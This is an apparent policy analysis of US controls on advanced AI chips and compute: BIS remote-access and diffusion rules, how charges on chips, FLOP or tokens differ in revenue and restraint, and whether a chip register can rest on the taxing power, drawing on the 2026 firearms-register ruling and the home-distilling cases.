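ECRA gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Requiring a licence for a new shipment based on how the buyer will use it is an ordinary end-use control. The duty on an operator whose chips arrived years ago is much more open to challenge, because the chips stay where they are when the operator changes customers.

BIS's past statements would help anyone challenging the rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, which suggests that it thought existing law was insufficient. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its issue, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's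 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

BIS also reinterpreted its October 2023 requirement that exporters get a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says that the requirement always covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing power, even below 12 million TPP, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a fair complaint, and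 BIS might have learned more about existing rentals by offering an amnesty for past ones.

### The worldwide quota that never took effect

The Biden administration had tried a more ambitious system in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), published on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for favoured buyers. It sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies could buy freely on certain conditions, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and the countries in between faced quotas. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the middle tier to airline passengers who can upgrade to business class but never to first. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced models.

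A customer in the middle tier could buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national limit of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. Senja's 2,000 chips would have exceeded the yearly allowance and used 4 per cent of Malaysia's limit.

Companies could exceed the quotas by becoming trusted buyers. American and allied cloud companies could apply once for approval to build data centres in many countries, but could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the United States and allied countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not pass chips on to other countries or rent them out there, and BIS had to receive the certificate before shipments above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, according to JD Supra.

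American chip and technology companies widely criticized the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*, while officials defended it as necessary to stay ahead of Chinese competitors. Nvidia and Oracle argued that buyers who ran out of American quota would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would lose both the sales and its influence over the buyers. The strength of this objection depends on whether Huawei could supply good chips in quantity. In early 2025 it could export very few, but a quota meant to last for years had to allow for Huawei's growth.

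Allied governments also protested. Seventeen EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier while Germany and France were in the top one, even though goods move freely within the EU's single market. A Polish university, for example, would have faced a limit that did not apply to German universities.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The replacement, issued in November 2026, formally abolished the tiers, the quotas and the control on model parameters. It kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, which the later controls needed in order to work.

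### Lists, quotas, uses and trusted buyers

Under a country list, Dunmore needs a licence to fill Senja's order because Senja is in Malaysia, even if all of Senja's customers are Malaysian hospitals. The test is easy to apply, since every seller knows where it is shipping, but buyers can avoid it by ordering through a country that isn't listed. BIS listed China first and is now listing the countries through which it thinks chips reach China. It will probably have to keep adding to the list, and each addition burdens more honest buyers.

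Quotas are the only approach that limits the total computing power sold to a country. If US officials misjudge a buyer in Malaysia, the national cap still limits how much that buyer can get. But they have to decide how much each country may buy, and those limits become outdated quickly as chips improve. Malaysia's quota, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, would have covered fewer than 15,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which each have a TPP of about 54,000. Quotas also need the cooperation of governments that resent them, as the reaction to the Diffusion Rule showed.

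An end-use control targets the concern most closely. Senja can rent to anyone until it gives Chinese companies more than 757 H100s' worth of capacity, and BIS never needs a file on Senja's hospital customers. However, the information needed to apply the rule is in Senja's customer records, which change daily, and Dunmore is legally required to ask for it at the time of sale. If Senja lies convincingly, Dunmore ships the chips and only Senja, which has no presence in the United States, has broken the rule.

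Under a trusted-buyer scheme, officials would inspect Senja once, approve its security and customer checks, and let it buy without a licence for each order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created such a scheme for data centres in 2024, allowing quick shipments to preapproved operators. The November rule abolished the data-centre version, but the general programme for approved buyers remains. Inspection takes up government staff time and costs the operator money, so small companies tend not to join. It also produces the most useful information, because officials see the data centre itself rather than relying on a form.

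The exemption for American buyers uses nationality as a simpler substitute for inspection. BIS can more easily sue and search an American company, but a company based in the US may still screen its customers poorly, and a careful Malaysian operator has no way to earn the same treatment.

Controlling the end use of large rentals and giving trusted status to any operator that passes an inspection would probably serve the government better than its current mix of rules. BIS could then raise the threshold to 120 million TPP, or about 7,600 H100s, which could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That would still catch a Chinese developer trying to train a model above the EU's threshold within a few months, and it would spare BIS from reviewing hundreds of smaller contracts. But it would also let through more of the rented capacity that companies use to run models for customers. Officials who worry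 as much about military use of finished models as about training would have reason to keep the lower threshold and hire more reviewers.

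## Choosing whether a charge should raise money or restrain

A government can make a chip sale or a training run more expensive instead of refusing it. It can also charge companies that already have to register or get a licence. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticise American lawmakers for arguing about which AI tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve. The purpose of a charge largely determines its rate, what the government charges for (the tax base) and where the money should go.

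### Four purposes

A charge meant to recover costs is set from the regulator's budget. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. If ten registered developers split that equally, each would owe $1 million. If they instead split it in proportion to training compute, and together used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year, Larkfield would owe $340,000 for its run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A second run of the same size would add about $320,000 to its fee and $360 million to its bill for chips, so the fee would hardly affect its plans. The money goes to the regulator, just as tobacco companies' fees help fund their supervision by the Food and Drug Administration.

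A charge that prices a harm should equal the damage an activity does to other people, measured in money. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. The company then decides whether the activity is still worth doing, and the government accepts the result. The method suits electricity, which utilities already meter, much better than catastrophic risk. If Larkfield's run had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the right charge would be $100 million. At 0.01 per cent it would be $10 million, and at 1 per cent it would be $1 billion, almost three times the cost of the run. Nobody yet knows which probability is closest. The charge influences the company's decision however the government spends the money, but there is an obvious case for spending it on the people harmed.

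To deter an activity, the government decides how much of it to tolerate and sets the charge high enough to reach that level. A charge that stops the activity entirely raises nothing. To raise general revenue, the government sets a low rate on something that many people buy and cannot easily avoid, and the money goes to the Treasury.

### Where revenue and restraint part ways

Suppose buyers would take 100,000 advanced chips a year at $30,000 each, and demand falls with the square of the price, so that doubling the price cuts sales to a quarter. If sellers pass the whole charge on to buyers:

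chips sold = 100,000 ÷ (1 + rate of charge)²

money raised = rate of charge × $30,000 × chips sold

| Charge | Price to the buyer | Chips sold | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 100,000 | $0 |
| 25 per cent | $37,500 | 64,000 | $480 million |
| 100 per cent | $60,000 | 25,000 | $750 million |
| 300 per cent | $120,000 | 6,250 | $562.5 million |
| 400 per cent | $150,000 | 4,000 | $480 million |

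Up to 100 per cent, raising the charge brings in more money and cuts sales, so the finance ministry and the security agencies can agree on it. Above 100 per cent, raising it still cuts sales but brings in less money, so the two want different things. Going from 100 to 300 per cent keeps another 18,750 chips off the market and reduces revenue by $187.5 million a year, or $10,000 a chip. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a charge restrains sales, since charges of 25 and 400 per cent raise the same sum.

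The rate that raises the most revenue depends on how strongly buyers react to price. If demand were inversely proportional to the cube of the price, revenue would peak at a charge of 50 per cent. If it were inversely proportional to the price itself, revenue would keep rising with the rate. Developers competing to build the best model may well be closer to the second case.

This uncertainty matters most when a charge is meant to deter purchases. Under the square rule, a charge of 216 per cent would cut sales to 10,000 chips. If demand instead fell only in inverse proportion to the price, buyers would still take about 31,600 chips, almost enough to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A government that wants a fixed maximum is better off with a quota or a licence, which limits the number directly.

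### Flat, per-unit, per-FLOP and percentage charges

The 5 per cent tax on Larkfield's run, worked out earlier, raises $18 million. A flat, per-unit or per-FLOP charge could collect the same sum today, but the four diverge as computing gets cheaper. Suppose new chips do twice as much work in an hour for the same $3 rent:

| Form of charge | Rate | Same run on new chips | Run ten times larger on new chips |
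|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $18 million per run | $18 million (10% of cost) | $18 million (1%) |
| Per unit | 15 cents per chip-hour | $9 million (5%) | $90 million (5%) |
| Per FLOP | About $1.04 per 10¹⁹ FLOP | $18 million (10%) | $180 million (10%) |
| Percentage | 5 per cent of the rent | $9 million (5%) | $90 million (5%) |

The flat charge falls hardest on the smallest developers that have to pay it. Inflation also erodes it, as it does any charge fixed in dollars. At 3 per cent inflation, such a charge loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, and legislators can leave it unchanged for much longer, as Congress did with the 1934 tax on machine guns.

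A flat charge per chip does not account for how much each chip can do. A charge of $7,500 comes to 47 cents per point of total processing performance (TPP) on an H100 but only 14 cents on Nvidia's B300, which is more than three times as fast. This would give buyers a reason to prefer the fastest chips, which is probably the opposite of what a security agency wants. Charging 47 cents per point on every chip would remove that reason and raise the charge on each B300 to about $25,600.

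As computing gets cheaper, a per-FLOP charge rises relative to the cost of computing, which suits restraint. But the total charge for the same task falls as methods improve and the task needs fewer FLOP. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that halves the FLOP its model needs to write the same code. Its tax halves, although the model replaces just as much human work. The lower tax is appropriate if the charge is meant to price electricity, because the company has probably cut its electricity use too, but not if it is meant to price danger, because a model with the same ability is no safer.

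A percentage charge keeps up with inflation and needs no adjustment for new chips, but it can only apply where there is a price. Larkfield pays rent, but Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so it has no bill to tax. Faivre and Cen warn that a sales tax on computing power would therefore encourage large companies to build their own facilities, and that a tax covering internal use would only make sense if charged per unit. For a charge on the largest runs, FLOP seems the better base, since a good register would already record it, and the legislature could review the rate every year or two.

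### What people have proposed

Most recent American proposals to tax AI concern its use, the electricity it consumes or the wealth of AI companies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists only two taxes on chips, one on computer equipment and the other a tariff or export fee.

The most developed bill on AI use is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress in August. Large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5 per cent, and the money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Casar told TaxProf Blog that taking the higher of the two figures stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At the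 starting rates, the token figure is the higher one only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, for instance because it gives many away.

The bill's tax would raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, as Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). That is sensible for a fund to help the unemployed but not for a regulator's budget, because a regulator's work doesn't shrink when unemployment is low. The bill would also do nothing to restrain training, because, as Faivre and Cen point out, taxes on tokens miss the development of models. Larkfield could train for 100 days without selling any tokens.

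The investor Mark Cuban proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers that would exempt open-source models and models people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. He expects it to raise up to $10 billion a year, according to Head Topics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure*. At 50 cents per million, that would take 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that customers would move to foreign providers.

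A fixed charge per token also becomes a heavier tax as token prices fall. The AI Daily Brief reports the objection that these prices have fallen about 200-fold a year, presumably for a fixed level of ability, since the newest models are still expensive. At a price of $5 per million tokens, a charge of 50 cents per million is a 10 per cent tax. If the price fell 200-fold, to 2.5 cents, the same charge would be 20 times the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem. The hedge fund Bridgewater has suggested a rate of 35 per cent, which it estimates could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax” to Fund Citizen Equity Stakes* (2026). That implies about $1.7 trillion of taxable AI use. Bridgewater would use the money to buy shares in AI companies for citizens.

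Representative Andrea Salinas proposes taxing the electricity of data centres above 1 megawatt at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and projects that this would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. If each of Larkfield's chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including power for its server and cooling, the training run would use 168 million kilowatt-hours and incur $1.7 million in tax. That is less than half a per cent of the run's cost, so the tax would raise money without deterring training.

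Critics of compute taxes mostly object that they fall on a tool of production. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a compute tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees for coconuts with their bare hands, and would rather tax the coconuts. Companies that pay more for AI pass the cost on to their customers, including other companies that pass it on again, and all of these companies have a reason to use less of a tool that makes them more productive. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, adds that a compute tax would drive investment abroad and do little for workers. Some supporters of taxing AI accept part of this criticism. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business sells to another, and Korinek, in *The future of tax policy*, separates services to final users from productive investment.

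This is a strong argument against using a compute tax to raise general revenue, but a much weaker one against charging for a harm that training itself causes, because the charge is then meant to make training more expensive. Faivre and Cen recommend charging near the start of the supply chain when production causes irreversible harm.

Gordon and Patel would raise money by taxing income from capital more heavily. The Tax Foundation, a research group that Leddy cites, would rather tax profits than deny tax breaks to data centres. Either tax would slow AI less, but a profits tax would collect nothing for now from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Ramzanali says are not profitable.

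### When the state earns from the sales it polices

Once a government takes a share of each sale, refusing one costs it money. With a 25 per cent charge, approving Senja's order for 2,000 chips would bring in $15 million, and an official with doubts about Senja's customers would know this when deciding. The problem exists whatever the rate, even below the rate that raises the most revenue, because the official is deciding on a single sale and not on the rate.

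In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, which it had banned that spring. A 25 per cent charge on H200 sales followed. On Tax Notes' *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports*, the contributing editor Robert Goulder explained the 2025 reversal as "Money, basically", but he was describing Nvidia's lobbying about its own lost sales, so his account is better evidence of the company's influence than of the government wanting revenue. He also complained that nobody knew who would collect the payments or where they would go.

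Owning part of the companies could create a longer-lasting conflict of interest. Senator Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. The policy analyst Tad DeHaven argues in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally while it holds a stake in them. If that government also licensed training, it would lose money whenever it refused a run that investors expected to pay off. Irwin and colleagues worry that a government living on AI income might have less reason to look after its citizens, as governments that live on oil income do.

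The best reply in favour of a charge is that smugglers get around bans. Suppose the government bans the sale of chips to a country, and smugglers deliver them anyway for $60,000 each. Under the demand used above, buyers there take 25,000 chips and the smugglers collect $750 million over the ordinary price. If the government had instead allowed the sales with a 100 per cent charge, buyers would have taken the same number of chips, but the government would have had the $750 million and a list of the buyers. A 300 per cent charge would do no better, because buyers would go back to the smugglers. The cost of smuggling therefore limits how much a legal charge can restrain sales, and a ban that forces smugglers to ask $150,000 keeps out far more chips than a 100 per cent charge would.

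The reply also holds only if the number of chips sold is all that matters. A foreign army will pay $60,000 for a chip more readily than a hospital will, so a price alone tends to leave the chips with the buyers a government fears most. Officials still need the power to refuse particular buyers, so they must still decide whether to give up revenue.

A legislature can reduce that temptation by sending the money to the Treasury instead of the licensing agency. The $480 million from a 25 per cent charge would be about 0.01 per cent of federal revenue, but it could easily make up most of the budget of a small agency that kept it. Charging the same fee whether officials approve or refuse an application would remove the reward for approval, but it would raise only enough to pay for the review.

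## Resting a register on the taxing power

Congress can also use a tax to justify a register. If it taxes each sale of an advanced chip, it can make sellers record the sales so that officials can check the tax. The register then rests on the taxing power, even if Congress cares more about who holds the chips than about the money. The National Firearms Act of 1934 used a tax in this way to put machine guns, silencers and some other weapons on a federal register, and the arrangement lasted for more than 90 years. Congress then cut the tax to zero for most categories of these weapons, and in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the register had lost its constitutional basis for the untaxed weapons.

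### Why present a register as a tax

Congress may tax activities that it cannot regulate directly. This was decisive in 1934, when courts read the commerce power narrowly, but it matters less for chips. TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, Dunmore sells them across the country, and Larkfield sells access to its model in every state, so the commerce power, as courts now read it, would cover nearly everything a register needs. A tax would mainly protect the register if the Supreme Court narrowed that reading.

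A tax may also be easier to pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget reconciliation bill, which changes taxes and spending, needs only a simple majority. A chip tax could go into such a bill, but the register might be excluded because the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget.

The design of the tax determines what information officials can ask for. Under the per-FLOP charge described earlier, about $1.04 per 10¹⁹ FLOP, what Larkfield owes depends on its training compute. Larkfield would therefore have to report the total, and an inspector could ask for chip records to check it. Officials could hardly ask for the results of weapons tests on a tax return, because those results don't affect the bill.

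Federal law also makes tax records confidential and lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share them with other agencies only in listed cases. Unless Congress added an exception, export-control officials at BIS might not be able to see a chip register that the IRS kept.

### The firearms register

Congress wanted to curb the weapons of Prohibition-era gangsters and knew its power over local gun sales was limited, so it taxed the weapons. Anyone who made or transferred one owed $200, roughly $5,000 in today's money, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026). Manufacturers, importers and dealers also owe a yearly occupational tax, now $500 or $1,000.

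The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) keeps the register, which lists each weapon with the name and address of the person entitled to it. A buyer must send ATF fingerprints, a photograph and a description of the weapon, including its serial number, and cannot take possession until ATF approves the application, which can take weeks. This approval requirement makes the scheme a licence as well as a register. Violations can be punished by up to ten years in prison.

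### How far the courts let a tax go

In the *License Tax Cases* (1867), the Supreme Court considered federal "licences" to sell liquor and lottery tickets, which Congress had sold even in states that banned the trade. The Court upheld them as taxes, but held that Congress could not authorise a business within a state in order to tax it. A licence of this kind would show that Larkfield had paid the tax, but a state that banned large training runs could still prosecute the company.

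In *United States v. Doremus* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a narcotics law that made dealers register, pay $1 a year and sell only on official order forms. The government had charged a Texas doctor with selling heroin without the form. The majority found that the form requirement had "some reasonable relation" to collecting the tax, since a paper trail made untaxed sales harder to hide. It did not treat Congress's probable aim of controlling drugs as a reason to strike the law down.

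Three years later, the Court set a limit on the taxing power. It had already struck down a federal law against child labour, so Congress tried a tax of 10 per cent of a year's net profits on companies that employed children. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), the justices held that this was a penalty. A company owed the tax only if it knew a child was under age, and it owed the full 10 per cent however many children it employed. Labor Department inspectors also helped to enforce the law. An ordinary tax on employers would have had little reason to include these features.

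The firearms law reached the Court in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). A dealer who had not paid the yearly occupational tax, then $200, argued that Congress was only pretending to tax the trade and wanted to suppress it. The justices refused to examine Congress's motives. The tax raised some money, though only $5,400 from 27 dealers in 1934. The justices called the registration provisions "obviously supportable as in aid of a revenue purpose".

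*United States v. Kahriger* (1953) extended this to gambling. Bookmakers had to pay $50 a year and give the tax collector their names and addresses. The Court upheld the law even though it had raised about $4.4 million, against a forecast of $400 million a year. It said it would step in only if a law contained provisions "extraneous to any tax need". The Court later overruled *Kahriger* on self-incrimination but not on the taxing power.

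The fullest list of what makes a payment a tax comes from *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012), which concerned the payment owed by people without health insurance. Chief Justice Roberts noted that people paid it with their income tax, it varied with income, the IRS collected it and it produced revenue. People also had a real choice, because the payment was usually cheaper than insurance and the IRS could not prosecute those who failed to pay. Roberts added that the taxing power lets Congress do no more than make someone pay money into the Treasury.

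Suppose Congress charged Dunmore $300 for each registered chip it sold and $30,000 for each unregistered one. The $300 is a tax under all these cases. The $30,000 looks like the penalty in *Drexel*, because it equals the full price of the chip and only a seller who breaks a rule pays it. Congress could still punish unregistered sales, as the firearms law does with prison terms, but the punishment would have to rest on the power that supports the register.

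The size of the charge is less of a problem. The $200 tax was severe in the 1930s, and Congress meant it to drive the weapons off the market. A court would probably accept a high tax on every chip sale, though Roberts warned that there are limits on Congress's power to control behaviour through taxes.

### The tax goes to zero

In 2025 the House of Representatives tried to remove silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns from the Act through a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that removing them broke the Byrd rule but let the tax cut stay, according to *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs*, a post on a firearms website. On 1 January 2026, the tax on making or transferring these weapons, and a miscellaneous class that includes pen guns, fell to $0. It stayed at $200 for machine guns and for destructive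 devices such as grenades. ATF (2026) updated its regulations to match the new rates, effective 10 June. Owners still had to register the untaxed weapons.

Gun owners, manufacturers and gun-rights groups sued on the day the president signed the bill, and 15 states took their side. Judge James Wesley Hendrix ruled for them on 5 August 2026.

He held that the taxing power could no longer support the rules for the untaxed weapons. Under *NFIB*, the essential feature of a tax is that it raises at least some revenue, and a $0 tax raises none. The closest precedent involved the same health-insurance law as *NFIB*. Congress cut the payment for going without insurance to zero in 2017, and two years later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the taxing power no longer supported the duty to buy insurance. The Supreme Court reversed that decision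 in 2021 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not rule on the tax question.

#### The occupational tax

The government's fallback argument relied on the yearly tax on dealers and manufacturers, which Congress had left unchanged. ATF said it used applications to find people who were trading without paying this tax. For example, someone who transfers silencers every month may be running a business and owe the tax.

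Hendrix answered that the occupational tax has its own register of businesses, which nobody had challenged. Most of the weapons also came from companies already paying the tax. Between 2016 and 2020 qualified manufacturers made 87.5 per cent of the silencers and 98.5 per cent of the short-barrelled shotguns. In 2025 ATF rejected 691 applications because of problems with the occupational tax, equal to about 0.03 per cent of the 2,195,034 transfers. It was unclear how many of the 691 involved unpaid tax.

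The small number of rejections could mean that the check works, since few dealers will apply without paying the tax if they know that ATF checks applications against its tax records. Hendrix's better argument was about the limits of federal power. If a tax on sellers could justify rules for everyone who owns the goods, Congress could use a $1 yearly tax on grocers to require fingerprints from anyone who wanted broccoli.

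Congress should tax what it wants to record. A yearly tax on chip dealers supports a list of dealers, but it would not clearly support a record of each chip and its owner. A tax on each sale supports a register of sales, and a tax on compute supports a register of training runs.

#### A power Congress had not used

The government also argued that the commerce power could support the register. Under modern case law, Congress can regulate goods that move between states and economic activity that substantially affects interstate trade. The plaintiffs had challenged the rules in general, so they had to show that no application of them was valid. Many silencers cross state lines, so if the government could rely on the commerce power, applying the rules to interstate sales might have been enough to defeat the challenge.

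Hendrix replied that Congress had not used the commerce power. The Act is in the tax code, under the heading "Taxes", and it covers a silencer given to a neighbour as well as one shipped to another state by a company. Two of its sections mention interstate trade or imports, but Hendrix argued that these suggest Congress knew how to invoke the commerce power and chose not to for the rest. The Gun Control Act of 1968, by contrast, ties its rules to interstate trade or to licensed dealers.

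### Can a court supply the missing power?

The rival view is that a court should uphold a law if any of Congress's powers can support it. The government relied on *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), in which the Supreme Court said that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress says it is using. The Fifth Circuit had gone further in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), a machine-gun case, writing that the Firearms Act could stand on "the preserved, but unused, power to tax" or on the commerce power.

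Hendrix accepted that Congress does not have to name the power it is using. But he said a judge must be able to find that power in the law's text and structure, as the Supreme Court did in *Woods* when it concluded that Congress was using its war power. He treated the remark in *Ardoin* as unnecessary to that decision and out of date. In 1995, in *United States v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity and the law required no link to interstate trade.

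Other judges could reasonably disagree. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the health-insurance payment as a tax, although Congress had called it a penalty, because it worked like a tax. By the same reasoning, a rule about selling silencers works like a rule about commerce, at least when the buyer lives in another state. But Congress wrote the same rules for interstate sales and for gifts between neighbours, so a judge who kept only the interstate part would be rewriting the law. Hendrix also noted that courts would almost certainly have rejected a commerce-based version in 1934, which makes it unlikely that Congress had one in mind.

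The government would have a stronger position in this dispute with a chip register, because hardly anyone makes advanced chips at home or gives them to neighbours. But a drafter can avoid the dispute altogether by invoking the commerce power in the law's text, which has almost no downside.

### One judge, then the whole country

Hendrix's order protects the plaintiffs, the members of the groups that sued, and their customers, for purchases from those companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges generally cannot issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. Other judges are also not bound by his reasoning. In *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, Diaz (2026) reported in August that similar cases were continuing in Missouri and Kentucky, where the Justice Department was defending the Act. The Firearms Policy Coalition, a plaintiff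 in the Missouri case, lists filings in that case from August 2025 to an order on 1 June 2026.

The government could have appealed Hendrix to the Fifth Circuit. On 11 August a group of Republican members of Congress urged it not to, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Daines (2026). They also asked the Justice Department to apply the ruling to everyone and to rewrite the regulations, because a later attorney general could undo an enforcement policy without notice.

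The government did not appeal. On 9 October, ATF announced that it would stop requiring approval or registration for the untaxed weapons nationwide. ATF calls this "enforcement discretion", meaning the law is unchanged but officials have chosen not to apply it. The National Law Review's *A Monumental Shift in NFA Enforcement* (2026) warns that unregistered weapons are still contraband under the statute and that enforcement could resume, for instance if Congress passed a new tax. An owner can have a weapon taken off the register by email but cannot put it back unless the attorney general declares an amnesty. Maryland has told residents that state rules still require federal registration.

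Within about two months, a ruling for a limited group of people had become national policy without any appeal court examining it. The same could happen to a chip register if the president at the time disliked it. If Larkfield won in a Texas court and the government declined to appeal, BIS could stop collecting any developer's filings.

### The distillers' case before the Supreme Court

Hendrix relied heavily on *McNutt v. Department of Justice*, which the Fifth Circuit decided on 10 April 2026. The case concerns a ban on distilling spirits at home, which Congress passed in the 1860s to prevent evasion of the liquor tax. The court held that the ban raises no revenue and even reduces it, because it stops people from making spirits that the government could tax. The court also rejected the government's argument under the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out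 its other powers. Such a law must be "plainly adapted" to its purpose, and the court thought that a ban on the taxed activity was not. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which includes the Fifth Circuit's opinion, asks the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, upheld the same ban in *Ream v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2026). According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional*, the court agreed that the taxing power alone did not authorize the ban but found it a necessary and proper way to collect the tax. Stills are easy to hide in homes, and in 1867 a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made in the United States escaped tax. The court said its decision depended on this history and would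 not let Congress ban home baking after taxing bread.

The Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026) shows that the justices agreed on 19 October to hear the case. The distillers' brief is due on 13 January 2027, and a decision should come by late June or early July, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor*.

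The ruling will matter more for a licence than for a register. The Fifth Circuit did not object to licensing and regulating distillers, because a licensed distiller makes spirits and pays the tax. The same reasoning would allow a register of taxed training runs. But if a tax law let officials refuse Larkfield's run because the model might be dangerous, the refusal would cost the Treasury $18 million under the per-FLOP charge, and the government could not easily call it a way to collect tax. Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would help the government only if developers had a long record of hiding taxable runs.

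A win for the government could also weaken Hendrix's ruling on the occupational tax, since judges would then defer more to Congress about what helps collect taxes. It would not help the government defend a register that has no tax behind it. The judge in the Kentucky firearms case already has to follow *Ream* because Kentucky is in the Sixth Circuit, but Larkfield has its head office in Austin and could sue in a court that has to follow *McNutt*.

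### Three drafts of a chip register

Suppose Congress wants to know who holds advanced chips and which developers are training very large models on them. Its lawyers write three versions of a bill.

#### A tax and nothing else

Under the tax draft, a company pays $300 for each advanced chip that it sells, or first uses itself, in the United States. The seller files the serial number, price and buyer before shipping. A developer reports where its chips are. The IRS runs the register, and the money goes to the Treasury. If Dunmore sold all of its 20,000 chips in the United States, it would owe $6 million a year.

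The draft passes *Doremus* and *Sonzinsky* easily, since a record of sales helps officials find unpaid tax. It avoids *Drexel* because every seller pays the same tax, whatever it has done wrong. Congress could even set the tax at $1 a chip, as low as the yearly tax on narcotics dealers, but Dunmore would then pay $20,000 a year, and the register might cost far more than that to run. A judge who follows *McNutt* could doubt whether the register was really adapted to collecting such a small tax.

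The register's contents are more of a problem. The buyer's name and the number of chips affect the tax, but the buyer's plans for the chips do not, so a court could call a question about those plans extraneous to any tax need. Training compute does not affect a per-chip tax either, so the law would also need a per-FLOP tax to justify recording it.

Exports leave another gap because Congress cannot tax them. A chip that Dunmore ships to Malaysia would be untaxed, as silencers are now. The government could argue that it needs the record to check that the chip left the country. That argument is better than the one about the occupational tax because it concerns the same tax and the same chip, but it would not justify tracking the chip for years after it arrived in Malaysia.

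The greatest weakness is that a later Congress could cut the $300 tax to zero in a reconciliation bill. The register would then be invalid unless other courts reject Hendrix's reasoning.

#### The commerce power alone

Under the commerce draft, anyone who sells or rents out an advanced chip "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce" must register, and so must anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on chips that have moved in such commerce. The draft has no tax. It opens with findings about the size of the chip trade and the harm that a dangerous model could do across state lines.

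None of the tax cases would threaten this draft. It also meets the objections in *Lopez*, because selling $600 million of chips and spending $360 million on a training run are plainly economic activities, and every duty includes a link to trade. Officials could ask for safety-test results, and Congress could add a power to refuse a run. The draft could include a fee to cover the register's costs, and the register would survive if Congress abolished the fee.

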